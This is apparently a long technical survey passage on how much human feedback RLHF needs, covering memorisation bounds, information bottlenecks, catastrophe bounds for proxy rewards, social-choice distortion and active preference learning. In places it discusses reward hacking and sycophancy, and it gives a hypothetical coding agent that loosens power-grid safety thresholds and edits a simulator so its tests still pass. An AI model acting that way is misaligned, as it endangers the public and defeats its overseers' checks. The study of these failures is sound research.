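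Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, make this argument for classifiers in general. If a network fits label noise, the information it holds about the noise grows in proportion to n, and the bound of Xu and Raginsky stops improving. They also prove a converse. For two-valued labels with training error r, the weights must hold at least

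(entropy of the noise in a label) − h(r)

bits of noise per label.

A developer can use this to find a minimum for ρ. Suppose raters are right 73% of the time on every pair, and the reward model mispredicts 10% of its training labels. The weights then hold at least 0.84 − 0.47 = 0.37 bits of noise per label, so no bound based on I(D; θ) can put the gap below 0.36. The actual gap is at least 0.17, since any model mispredicts at least 27% of new labels.

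Nobody appears to have measured ρ for a reward model. The closest work is *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025). It defines "unintended memorisation" as the information a model holds about its dataset beyond what the data-generating process would explain, which has the same form as ρ. Morris and colleagues trained small transformers, with about 80,000 to 7 million parameters, on random strings, which contain no pattern to generalise. Memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, and doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised this only slightly.

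If the same rate holds for a model with 7 billion parameters, about a thousand times the size of the largest of these, it could memorise about 25 billion bits. That is enough to store every label in a dataset of 15 million comparisons, along with many of the prompts. On ordinary text, the models Morris and colleagues studied memorised until they reached capacity, then memorised less as they began to learn general patterns. Preference datasets are usually too small to fill a large model's capacity. But a model may store far less than its capacity during a short fine-tuning run, and the study did not include reward models.

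### Limiting what the weights retain

*The Alignment Bottleneck* suggests adding noise to training updates, stopping early, mixing the posterior with the prior, or compressing the weights. It gives an explicit bound on ρ only for compression, where ρ is at most ln K if the compressed weights can take at most K values.

The same argument bounds all of I(D; θ) by ln K, so the capacity term is unnecessary. For an update of 3,426 bits, the size of the programming student's update in the work of Zhu, Alur and Kang, the bound on the average gap over 10,000 comparisons is 0.34. Adding a capacity of 1 bit per label, as the paper's formula does, raises the bound to 0.68.

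Mutual information also has a provable limit under randomised training. Xu and Raginsky consider the Q that minimises R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/b, where a larger b puts more weight on fitting the labels. The solution multiplies each model's prior probability by e^(−b·R̂) and rescales, much as the KL penalty in RLHF gives a reweighted reference policy. Replacing one training example changes any model's probability by a factor of at most e^(2b/n), which is a form of differential privacy. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) cites a limit on mutual information under differential privacy. Here that limit is 2b²/n nats, so the average gap is at most b/n.

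With b = 500 and 10,000 labels, the average gap is at most 0.05 for a network of any size. The restriction affects the training error. Lowering the error from 50% to 27% multiplies a model's weight by e^115, so training finds such models only if they make up more than about e^(−115) of the prior. Sampling exactly from the weighted distribution is also impractical for a large network.

Harutyunyan and colleagues try to keep label noise out of the weights directly. Labels enter a classifier's training only through the error signal at the output, so an auxiliary network learns to predict that signal without access to the label, and the classifier trains on the predictions. They tested limits on label information using handwritten digits with 80% of the labels wrong. Training accuracy stayed near 20%, the share of correct labels, and the classifier did well on clean images. Networks with standard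 regularisation memorised wrong labels. Harutyunyan and colleagues did not test the method on preferences, where raters' errors are unlikely to be so random.

Memorised prompts need a different remedy, because plain mutual information overstates their harm. If the weights reveal a 2,000-bit prompt, the mutual information rises by 2,000 bits, and a single real-valued measurement can add infinitely many. Steinke and Zakynthinou instead use conditional mutual information (CMI), which counts at most one bit per training example. In their setup, a coin flip decides which example from each of n pairs goes into the training set. CMI is the information the trained model reveals about the coin flips to someone who can see all 2n examples. The average gap is at most √(2·CMI/n).

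Suppose a model trained on 10,000 examples reveals only 100 of its training prompts, at 2,000 bits each. The bound of Xu and Raginsky is 2.6, which is vacuous. With CMI, the 100 prompts count as 100 bits, and the bound is 0.12. CMI gives no similar reduction for memorised label noise if the noise reveals which examples the model trained on. In the worst case, CMI is 1 bit per example and the bound is again vacuous. These bounds also hold only on average, and Markov's inequality turns them into rather weak guarantees for a single dataset.

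### Reward models with an information bottleneck

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, apply a limit on information to reward modelling itself. Their model turns each answer into a compressed representation and calculates the reward from that. Training maximises

I(representation; preference) − λ·I(answer; representation | preference),

where λ sets how strongly to penalise details of the answer that do not bear on the preference. Neither quantity is easy to calculate, so in practice the model predicts a normal distribution for each representation and pays a penalty for its KL divergence from a fixed one.

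Miao and colleagues simulated human raters with a reward model of 7 billion parameters, and flipped 25% of its labels in one version of the data. An ordinary reward model of 1.4 billion parameters led to overoptimisation, and label noise made this worse. With the bottleneck, the true score kept rising along with the estimated one, with or without label noise.

However, the penalty does not limit ρ, because it restricts the information in each answer's representation, not in the weights of the network that produces it. The PAC-Bayes theorem for the variational reward model failed for the same reason. InfoRM may well reduce memorisation, but its evidence comes from the behaviour of the trained policies.

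The bottleneck also helps detect reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how far each answer's representation lies from the representations of the original fine-tuned model's answers, relative to their spread. Answers that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking lay much further away than normal ones. This distance detects answers unlike those the policy gave before reinforcement learning, which is a matter of coverage rather than of how much the weights have memorised.

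### Sycophancy and reward hacking as fitting the channel

*The Alignment Bottleneck* uses the split between target and residual to explain reward hacking and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It argues that once the weights hold as much information about the target as the feedback can carry, further training can only fit the residual, such as raters' noise and biases.

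The formal version assumes a training loss near zero and a high floor, and concludes that KL(Q‖P) must be large. Under the canonical loss, it is almost impossible for both assumptions to hold. The floor applies even to the best answer for each prompt and label, so if it is 0.8, the average canonical loss on 10,000 training items will also be about 0.8 or more, whatever the weights have memorised. Under an ordinary loss, the training loss can be near zero, but the floor and the PAC-Bayes bound then concern different risks, and the conclusion does not follow without a result relating the two.

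The explanation is reasonable as an informal account of random noise. A reward model that fits 90% of labels from raters who are right 73% of the time must have learned some of their mistakes, and a policy can exploit those errors in the reward. This is consistent with the InfoRM simulations, in which label noise made overoptimisation worse.

The account fits sycophancy less well. Russo and Zou define the signal in a dataset as what a replication would preserve, and the noise as what would change. Raters who favour flattery will favour it again in a new set of labels, so the tendency counts as signal. If it is the same in every possible dataset, learning it adds no information about which dataset the model was trained on, and ρ does not increase. The mismatch term might increase if the prior gave flattering models a low probability. If the tendency could have taken any of 16 equally likely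 forms, learning which one adds at most 2.8 nats in total, which contributes at most 0.012 to the gap with 10,000 labels.

A developer could therefore almost eliminate memorisation and still train a sycophantic model. In the paper's terms, the harm from sycophancy counts towards β, the part of the true loss that the observable loss does not measure.

A small ρ does not rule out reward hacking either. In the earlier example with four answers, one unlucky label made the reward model overrate an answer with an invented source, and the greedy policy lost 1.0 in true reward. Memorising the noise in that label adds at most 0.84 bits to ρ. In a dataset of 10,000 labels, this raises the bound on the generalisation gap by at most about 0.005.

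## How the feedback needed grows with the complexity of what is wanted

The error floor for 1,024 possible targets implied that an assistant needs at least 8 bits of feedback to be right 90% of the time. A system that runs a power grid can go wrong in far more ways than ten yes-or-no features can describe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) conclude in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that people would have to supply an impractically large number of bits before a very capable system could safely maximise a reward learned from that feedback, but this conclusion depends heavily on their assumptions.

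### A true reward and its proxy

The model has a designer, an agent and an environment. An outcome is everything the agent will observe, such as years of software logs. The true reward r* gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer cannot write r* down, so they send the agent a message, such as labels, code or written principles. The agent builds a proxy reward r̂ from the message before it learns how the environment works, then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards depend only on the outcome, which is what "consequentialist" means here.

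If the message is k bits long, the data-processing inequality gives

k ≥ I(r*; r̂),

so any lower bound on this mutual information is also a lower bound on the length of the message.

In an example from Marklund and colleagues, a utility company rewards a coding agent for having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. The company could patch either loophole once it knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible loopholes to list in advance.

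They define catastrophe relative to two baselines, each based on a different kind of ignorance. The contemporary value V₀ is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or r*. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value V̄ is the best expected true reward when the agent understands the environment perfectly but maximises a reward that contains no information about r*. A superintelligent robot with such a goal might rearrange the world to suit it. An outcome of training is catastrophic if the expected true reward falls below a threshold V†, which can lie anywhere between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second case. If V† equals V₀, any system that does even slightly worse than the best uninformed policy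 counts as a catastrophe.

### The number of bits

The main theorem states that an agent can reach the threshold only if

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p)·kl(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

As in the PAC-Bayes proof, kl is the KL divergence between the distributions of two coin flips. Each outcome has a probability, averaged over environments, that an agent trying to produce it would succeed, and the attainability p is the largest of these probabilities. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that r* is independent of what is attainable.

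A simplified case from the paper shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, with reward 1, and the rest have reward 0. A policy picked at random is safe 95% of the time. The outcomes fall into a million groups, and the environment makes only one group attainable. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, and the agent will choose its favourite outcome from that group, so the proxy needs a good favourite in nearly every group. Making the favourites safe in 90% of groups instead of 1% takes at least kl(0.9‖0.01), or 5.5 bits, per group. Because the groups are independent, these costs add up to 5.5 million bits. (The general formula replaces 0.01 with 0.06 and gives 3.2 million.)

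With raters who are right 73% of the time, conveying 5.5 million bits takes at least 35 million comparisons. Collecting that many would be expensive but feasible, since it is a little over twice the size of the StackExchange dataset used for *WorldPM*. If each outcome were attainable in only one in a trillion environments, the number of comparisons needed would be a million times larger.

For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy would need a contingency plan with millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte figure is hard to justify, because the theorem gives the number of bits needed to find some safe outcome, not to describe it in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, finding one takes about 20 bits, however long the logs are. It would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably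 rare, perhaps because most possible logs are random noise. A designer could exclude noise with a short rule, but the theorem's independence assumption doesn't allow such rules.

### Which assumptions produce the large number

The table changes one assumption at a time in the simplified case. The target is still a safe outcome 90% of the time.

| Assumption | Least number of bits |
|---|---|
| As in the theorem | 5.5 million |
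| The agent can already recognise a set of outcomes that are 80% safe | 53,000 |
| Each outcome belongs to a cell of a million equally good ones, attainable independently | 8.7 |
| The designer sends the message after learning what is attainable | 5.5 |

Mutual information excludes information about r* that the agent already has. An agent that could recognise outcomes with an 80% chance of being safe would need only kl(0.9‖0.8), or 0.053 bits, per group. Training on human writing gives a language model a good deal of this prior information. But the 80% must also hold for the outcomes the agent chooses, and optimisation tends to select outcomes whose safety the agent has overestimated.

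The third row concerns generalisation. Marklund and colleagues extend their theorem to outcomes grouped into known cells, with equal rewards within each cell and independent rewards between cells. The attainability of a whole cell then replaces that of a single outcome. They argue that grouping outcomes hardly helps, because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. In the extreme case they consider, either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is. If each outcome's attainability is independent instead, at least one outcome in a cell of a million is attainable in 63% of environments, and the factor of a million falls to 1.6. The truth probably lies between these extremes, so the theorem doesn't determine how much generalisation helps.

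When the reward has more structure, the feedback needed can be calculated without considering which outcomes are attainable. Suppose r* is linear in 4,096 known features, and the weights and features both have length at most 1. Then a list of 41^4,096 reward functions is enough to match any such r* to within 0.05, and a message of about 22,000 bits can pick one from the list. An agent that maximises the chosen function loses at most 0.1 compared with the best policy, in every environment. However, people's wishes may not be linear in any known features, especially for outcomes that nobody has imagined.

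The last row shows that the feedback needed depends heavily on when the designer communicates. If the designer can see the list of attainable outcomes, naming the first safe one takes about 8 bits on average, close to the minimum in the table. If the agent instead proposes plans one at a time, it needs about 100 verdicts on average. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on this kind of continual feedback, which their theorem does not cover. The verdicts would have to be very accurate, because when only 1% of plans are safe, a reviewer who wrongly passes 1% of unsafe plans approves about as many unsafe plans as safe ones.

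Restricting what the agent can do also helps. If permissions and physical barriers made half of the attainable outcomes safe, even an agent with an arbitrary goal would be safe half the time. Such restrictions violate the assumption that r* is independent of which outcomes are attainable.

### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

Marklund and colleagues also prove a positive result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent maximises the proxy minus a KL penalty for departing from an even choice among the best uninformed policies. This is the RLHF objective with λ in place of 1/β, so a larger λ means harder optimisation. For any limit on the number of bits, however small, some proxy within the limit and some λ above zero together achieve more than V₀. The result requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value.

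The proof uses the proxy η·r* plus random noise, so when η is small, the proxy carries little information about r*. As λ rises from zero, the true reward initially increases at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the uninformed policies. Suppose there are two such policies, worth 1 and 0, and the agent starts by choosing either with equal probability. With η = 0.1, the proxy contains less than 0.004 bits about which is better. At λ = 0.1, the expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.5025.

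The theorem guarantees only that some improvement is possible, and that improvement may be as tiny as this one. It also does not apply to every proxy. In the earlier example with the invented source, one unlucky label made even KL-regularised training worse than no training. The theorem also does not specify which λ a developer should choose.

It is unclear how far the catastrophe theorem applies to today's assistants. Marklund and colleagues claim that their results cover any objective that current industrial methods produce. But they note that developers usually stop training early and deploy models with frozen weights, and that these models do not explicitly maximise a reward. They leave open whether such systems are safe.

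### Agreement between people and machines

Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) measures the feedback needed by how much people and AI systems must communicate before they agree. There are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. (M yes-or-no objectives would give 2^M possible targets.) Each objective gives every possible situation a score between 0 and 1, and each agent has its own beliefs about which situation it is in. The agents exchange messages and update their beliefs until, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

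Nayebi proves that in some cases every method of communication needs at least on the order of

M·N²·log(1/ε)

bits, even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. With 5 objectives, 10 agents and ε = 0.01, this is about 3,300 bits, leaving out an unknown constant. That is a modest amount. It becomes prohibitive only when there are very many agents or objectives. For a million agents, the same formula gives 33 trillion bits.

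The N² depends on the requirement of mutual agreement. Developers who collect one rating from each person and announce the average need only about N ratings per objective, but this does not count as agreement in Nayebi's model, because a person who hears the average may still believe something else. Ordinary RLHF aggregates people's judgements without asking them to agree, so the N² does not apply to it directly.

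A stronger bound adds a term that grows with the number of possible situations D:

M·N²·(D·ν + log(1/ε)),

where ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. This bound applies to agents who update gradually and construct a shared set of initial beliefs before discussing the objectives. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, D is about a million. With ν = 0.1, the new term is about 105,000, compared with 6.6 for log(1/ε), and every further fact doubles it.

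If the agents share the same initial beliefs, ν is zero and the new term disappears. An earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), cites Aaronson's theorem that two such agents need only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, regardless of the number of situations. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 2,000 messages. Nayebi considers shared initial beliefs unrealistic even between two people.

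Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a short list of values for AI systems. Cutting the list from 20 objectives to 5 makes the lower bound four times smaller, and one term of his upper bound grows with M³, so that term becomes 64 times smaller. But a short list can leave out something important. The utility company in the earlier example had only two objectives, and the agent met both by making the grid more dangerous.

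A second recommendation is to direct oversight towards rare, dangerous situations. If one situation in a million is hazardous, 100,000 random samples will miss it 90% of the time. Nayebi therefore argues that reward hacking is inevitable somewhere when there are many situations and few samples. The argument is most convincing for hazards that do not resemble anything in the sample.

### Preferences that differ in strength

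When people want different things, a learner also needs to know how much each of them cares. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain why pairwise labels can hide this. They assume that each person's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward differences multiplied by η, so a larger η means more consistent choices.

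Suppose answer A contains a table and answer B is plain text. Most users slightly prefer the table, but 10% use screen readers that handle tables badly. With η = 10, the following two populations produce the same labels.

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| How much the 90% prefer A | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| How much the 10% prefer B | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Share of labels for A | 56.0% | 56.0% |
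| Average reward of A minus that of B | −0.055 | +0.004 |

B is better on average in the first population and A in the second. If each user gives one anonymous label, the developer cannot tell which population they have, however many labels they collect, because the logistic curve is almost flat for strong preferences.

Halpern and colleagues measure the possible damage with a ratio called distortion. It is the highest average reward any policy could achieve divided by the average reward of the chosen policy, in the worst case that fits the labels. If each person's less-preferred answer is worth 0, choosing A in the first population gives an average reward of 0.045 when 0.10 was possible, a ratio of 2.2.

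Weaker majority preferences can make the ratio larger. Suppose the majority prefers A by a tiny amount d and a minority prefers B by 1. The labels split evenly when the minority's share is about ηd/2. B is then worth ηd/2 on average and A about d, so the ratio is η/2. The labels would look the same with A and B swapped, so a learner that always picks one answer risks this loss. With two answers, tossing a coin would secure at least half of the best value. But Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Gölz and colleagues that when each person gives one comparison and η is large, every method, including those with randomised policies, has a distortion of at least about η/2 in some case.

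Standard reward modelling can have higher distortion than the lower bound of η/2. With unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by how often people would prefer them to a random alternative. This is the Borda rule from voting theory, which favours broad appeal over strength of feeling. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case distortion of reward modelling is at least about η and at most of order η². Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win at least half of pairwise votes against any other policy, matches the η/2 lower bound.

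More informative questions can recover some of the information missing from single labels. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which two comparisons per person are enough, under mild conditions, to identify the whole mix of preferences. In the example, if each person faced the same choice twice and answered independently each time, 42.3% of the first population would contradict themselves, compared with 42.7% of the second. Detecting that difference would take about 50,000 people.

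Knowing which group each person belongs to makes the problem far easier. Screen-reader users choose A in 1.8% of comparisons in the second population but almost never in the first. If 250 labels from these users contain no votes for A, the second population is very unlikely, since it would produce no such votes only 1% of the time. This inference assumes that both groups have the same η, so a difference in attention between them could mislead the developer.

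### Learning from small groups

A real reward model has many weights to learn for each group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) studies this problem, starting from an existing method, MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a separate reward model to each group's labels and then trains a policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. The estimation theorem applies to each group separately, so a group's error depends on its own number of labels. If 10,000 comparisons come from the two groups in proportion to their size, the majority supplies 9,000 and the minority 1,000, and the bound on the minority's error is three times the majority's. Matching the majority's accuracy would take 9,000 minority labels, or 90,000 labels in total if the developer recruits at random.

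Mukherjee and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with film reviews, in which the majority preferred positive reviews and the minority preferred concise ones. MaxMin-RLHF performed worse for the minority as the minority's share of the data fell. The minority had to supply about 20% of the labels before the method performed nearly as well for them as for the majority.

Groups that want many of the same things can share labels. Suppose each group has 100 weights, 90 of them shared, and the developer knows which. All 10,000 labels then help estimate the shared weights, and the minority's other 10 weights are estimated from its 1,000 labels alone. If every weight is equally easy to learn, the minority's squared error is proportional to 90/10,000 + 10/1,000 = 0.019, compared with 100/1,000 = 0.1 for a model trained only on the minority's labels. That model would need about 5,300 minority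 labels to do as well.

In practice, developers don't know in advance which preferences the groups share. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore learn K common traits from everyone's labels and describe each group's weights as a mixture of them. With 20 groups, 100 features and 3 traits, the model has 340 free parameters instead of 2,000. If the traits were already known, a new group would add only two parameters.

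The method saves labels in this way only when there are more groups than traits. With two groups and two or more traits, the traits can be the two groups' own weights. The model can then represent anything that separate models can, so maximum likelihood gives the same estimates. Mukherjee and colleagues report win rates up to 20% higher than those of MaxMin-RLHF in experiments with an underrepresented minority. With only two groups, such a gain would have to come from the training process, because the method needs no fewer labels in theory.

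### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates range from a few bits to trillions mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how much one judgement reveals about other cases. Marklund and colleagues assume that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about outcomes outside its cell. Nayebi's larger bound likewise comes from agents whose beliefs may differ separately in every situation. Linear rewards, shared initial beliefs and common traits all let one piece of feedback settle many cases.

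For ordinary requests, the evidence suggests that the values of different answers share structure. *Skywork-Reward-V2* could not have succeeded with 290,000 comparisons if the value of each new answer were independent of the rest. But its tests used answers from existing models. A far more capable agent might find plans unlike anything in the data, and past judgements would be much less informative about those plans. The number of bits of feedback needed would then depend mostly on whether people can still give feedback after the agent has found such a plan and before it acts.

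## Choosing which questions to ask

A developer who sees each label before choosing the next question can sometimes learn the same rule from far fewer labels than one who chooses questions at random. Statisticians call this active learning. The reduction depends on how often raters make mistakes and which questions they get wrong.

### Searching for a cut-off

Suppose raters accept answers up to a certain length and reject longer ones. If lengths are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and are evenly spread, misplacing the cut-off by 0.01 misjudges 1% of answers. With 100 randomly chosen answers, the nearest one on each side of the cut-off is on average about 0.01 away. Reducing the error to 0.01 therefore takes on the order of 100 random labels, and halving the error takes twice as many.

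A learner that chooses its questions can first ask about an answer of length 0.5. If the rater accepts it, the cut-off lies higher, so the learner asks about 0.75 next. Each label halves the interval that contains the cut-off, and therefore the possible error. After seven labels, the interval is 1/128 wide, or about 0.008.

Random mistakes make the search longer but preserve most of the reduction in labels. If raters give the wrong verdict one time in ten, each label carries 0.53 bits. Finding which hundredth of the scale contains the cut-off takes log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, so the learner needs at least 13 labels. A simple method is to ask five raters each question and follow the majority. For seven questions, this takes 35 labels and gets all seven verdicts right 94% of the time.

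The saving shrinks to a constant factor if raters become less reliable near the cut-off, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for options of nearly equal value. Suppose the log-odds of acceptance fall steadily from 5 at one end of the scale to −5 at the other. The precision of the estimated cut-off is 1 divided by its squared standard error. In large samples, a label on an answer that raters accept with probability p adds 100·p(1 − p) to this precision, which is 25 at the cut-off and 9.9 on average over the scale. A standard error of 0.01 requires a precision of 10,000, so it needs at least 400 labels with ideal questions and about 1,010 with random ones. The ratio stays near 2.5 however small the target error is.

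### When choosing helps

Some rules are hard to search for even with perfect raters, and the disagreement coefficient measures this difficulty. It is based on the rules that differ from the best one on at most a share r of cases. D(r) is the share of cases on which at least one of these rules differs from the best one, and the coefficient is the largest value of D(r)/r for r no smaller than the target error.

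For cut-offs, the rules within r of the best one differ from it only on cases within r on either side, so the coefficient is 2. A learner that asks only about cases where the surviving rules disagree can then keep discarding a fixed fraction of the cases. In general, the number of labels it needs grows with the coefficient and the logarithm of 1/ε.

Suppose raters accept every length except possibly those in one band of width 0.01. A rule that rejects such a band differs from "accept everything" on only 1% of cases, but the possible bands together cover the whole scale, so the coefficient is 100. Any learner has to check about 100 lengths to rule out a rejected band. Developers face the same problem when they look for rare failures that resemble nothing else.

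A different type of question can sometimes restore the saving. In *Active classification with comparison queries*, Kane, Lovett, Moran and Zhang (2017) let the learner also ask which of two cases lies further from the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. Their inference dimension is the smallest k such that any set of k cases contains at least one whose label can be inferred from the replies about the others. If k is small, replies about a random sample of 2k cases determine the labels of about half of the remaining cases, and repeating this on the rest takes only a logarithmic number of rounds. They prove that the dimension is small for linear rules with a large margin, meaning that no case lies very close to the boundary. The basic argument assumes correct replies.

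Choosing questions helps less if nothing limits where raters err. Suppose even the best rule mispredicts a share ν of the labels. In the worst case, any method needs on the order of ν²/ε² labels to come within ε of that rule's error rate, while random sampling needs on the order of ν/ε². For ν = 0.27, choosing questions therefore reduces the number of labels by a factor of about four at most, ignoring constants.

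### An active preference algorithm

For linear rewards, a learner can work out which comparisons would teach it most. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, measure the uncertainty of a pair with feature difference x by

u(x) = √(xᵀH⁻¹x), where H = λI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)·xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The sum runs over the pairs that raters have already compared, pᵢ is the predicted probability of the first answer winning, and λ is a small constant. Roughly speaking, u(x) is the standard error of the estimated reward difference. The matrix H also describes a confidence set around the estimated weights, which shrinks in the direction of each new comparison. The algorithm repeats four steps:

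1. Fit the weights to all the labels so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Calculate u(x) for every pair of answers to every prompt.
3. Ask a rater about the pair with the largest u(x).
4. Add the label to the data and update H.

After n labels, the algorithm averages its n estimates and chooses the answer with the highest estimated reward for each prompt.

In the earlier example with the invented source, all but one comparison was between answers that differed only in their headings. With 100 labels and roughly even votes, u is about 0.2 for headings and 2 for invented sources, so the algorithm would choose a question about sources next. If it had chosen all 100 questions, it would have split them about equally, and u would be about 0.28 for both.

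Das and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret on the worst prompt is at most of order

d·√(κ/n),

leaving out logarithms and a factor for the size of the weights. Here κ is 1/γ, the inverse of the smallest slope of the logistic curve. The bound contains no coverage coefficient, because the algorithm creates its own coverage.

The proof compares the best answer to a prompt with the answer the policy chose. The regret is at most the error in their estimated reward difference, which is at most the pair's uncertainty u(x) times the radius of the confidence set. At every step, the algorithm asked about a pair whose u was at least as large. Each question reduces the uncertainty in its own direction, so the squared uncertainties of all n questions add up to only about κ·d·ln n. The average u therefore falls roughly as √(κd/n), and the radius contributes another factor of √d to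 the regret bound.

### How random questions can fail

Das and colleagues also construct a case in which choosing prompts at random leads to a bad policy. The case has N prompts with two answers each, and the first answer is always better by the same amount. On all but one prompt, the two answers differ only in feature 1. On the remaining prompt, the first answer is worse in feature 1 but better overall because of feature 2.

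If N = 10,000 and the reward difference is 9.2, raters pick the better answer 99.99% of the time. With 500 random prompts, there is at least a 90% chance that the exceptional prompt never appears and every label favours the first answer. Maximum likelihood then puts all the weight on feature 1, and the policy picks the wrong answer on the exceptional prompt. An active learner would ask about that prompt almost immediately, because no other prompt gives information about feature 2.

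The loss of 9.2 is for the worst prompt, and the average over all 10,000 is less than 0.001. The result also depends on having far fewer labels than prompts, because 30,000 random questions would include the exceptional prompt with a probability of 95%. Random sampling is therefore a poor choice mainly when a rare prompt matters a great deal. The active learner also relies on features that distinguish this prompt from the others. If the features do not capture the danger, u(x) will not be large.

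### Leaving settled pairs alone

A pair can have a large u(x) even when it is already clear which answer is better. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) therefore subtracts the estimated reward gap from the half-width of its confidence interval. If the estimate is 3 ± 1, the first answer is almost certainly better, and the result is −2. If the estimate is 0.1 ± 0.3, either answer could be better, and the result is 0.2. The paper's greedy algorithm selects the pair with the largest result, which here is the second pair, even though its interval is narrower.

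They illustrate the saving with d pairs that each depend on a separate weight. The reward difference is ε for one pair and 1 for the rest. Ignoring constants and logarithms, asking about the pair with the widest interval takes d/ε² labels to order every pair correctly, because it measures all the pairs equally well. The greedy algorithm takes d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000.

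The saving is large because every pair must be put in the right order. A developer willing to lose 0.1 in reward could ignore the last pair, and then about d labels would be enough for either method. Close pairs also take many labels to order because raters split almost evenly on them, and selecting a pair cannot make raters judge it more carefully.

Zhao and Jun also analyse a more elaborate algorithm whose number of labels depends on the actual reward gaps rather than the worst possible ones. They prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the leading term of this number is within a constant factor of a lower bound for any method. The constant is about 1.2 if no reward difference exceeds 2, but 51 if differences can reach 6. The algorithm asks all its questions again at the end, because the confidence theorem requires that the choice of questions not depend on the labels used in the final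 fit.

### Exploring before asking people

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to learn what its actions do as well as what people want. Only the second task needs human labels. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two as follows:

1. The agent explores the environment without feedback and builds a model of how actions lead from one situation to another.
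2. Using this model, the algorithm picks pairs of policies whose average features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered. The agent runs them to produce pairs of trajectories.
3. People compare all the pairs in one batch.
4. The algorithm fits a linear reward to the labels and finds the best policy for it.

The rule for picking pairs resembles that of Das and colleagues, but leaves out the factors pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Without these factors, the rule does not depend on any label, so people never have to wait for the agent between questions. Developers can also reuse the trajectories to learn a different reward.

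For a regret of ε, the number of human labels is of order κ²d²/ε², leaving out logarithms, bounds on the features and weights, and a polynomial in the length of the trajectories. It does not depend on the number of possible situations or actions. Zhan and colleagues compare this with an earlier algorithm that asked people throughout exploration and needed on the order of

(|S|²·|A|·d + κ²d²)/ε²

labels, where |S| is the number of situations and |A| the number of actions. With 1,000 situations, 10 actions, 10 features and total rewards of at most 2, the numerators are about 100 million for the earlier algorithm and 9,000 for the new one. The number of trajectories stays the same, so the saving matters when people's time costs more than running the agent. It would not help a chatbot that writes single answers, since adding a word to a text has no unknown consequences.

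The factor κ still grows exponentially with r_max, the largest total reward of a trajectory. (The paper's formula for κ has 2r_max in the exponents, but the slope of the logistic curve gives r_max.) In a task of 20 steps, each with a reward of up to 1, κ is about 485 million. Zhan and colleagues avoid this by having people compare two possible actions at a single step, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. Then κ depends only on how much one action can change the total reward. If a single mistake never lowers the total by more than 2, κ is 9.5. But people have to foresee the long-term effects of each action, which may be harder than judging a finished trajectory.

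Asking for comparisons in a few large batches is a compromise between choosing every pair in advance and waiting for a person's answer before choosing the next pair. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines this batching with randomised exploration and active selection of queries.

### Exploring during training

In online RLHF, the policy being trained generates the answers that raters compare, so the labelled answers change as the policy does. The developer must still choose which policy generates each answer in a pair. A bad choice can make the number of labels needed grow exponentially with the range of rewards.

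Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace one cause of this scaling to comparing good answers with poor ones. Suppose two good answers have rewards of 8 and 6, and raters always compare them with a poor answer whose reward is 0. The better answer loses about once in 2,980 comparisons and the other about once in 400, so detecting any difference takes hundreds of labels. If raters compare the two good answers directly, they choose the better one 88% of the time.

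*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that drawing both answers from the current policy can also fail. The paper studies optimistic methods, which favour answers that might be very good. In its example, answer A has reward 1, and B and C have reward 0. The method measures rewards relative to a fixed policy that mostly gives A. If the first comparison is between B and C, how either compares with A remains unknown, so the method assumes that one or both could be far better than A. The policy then produces only B and C, and comparing them reveals nothing about A.

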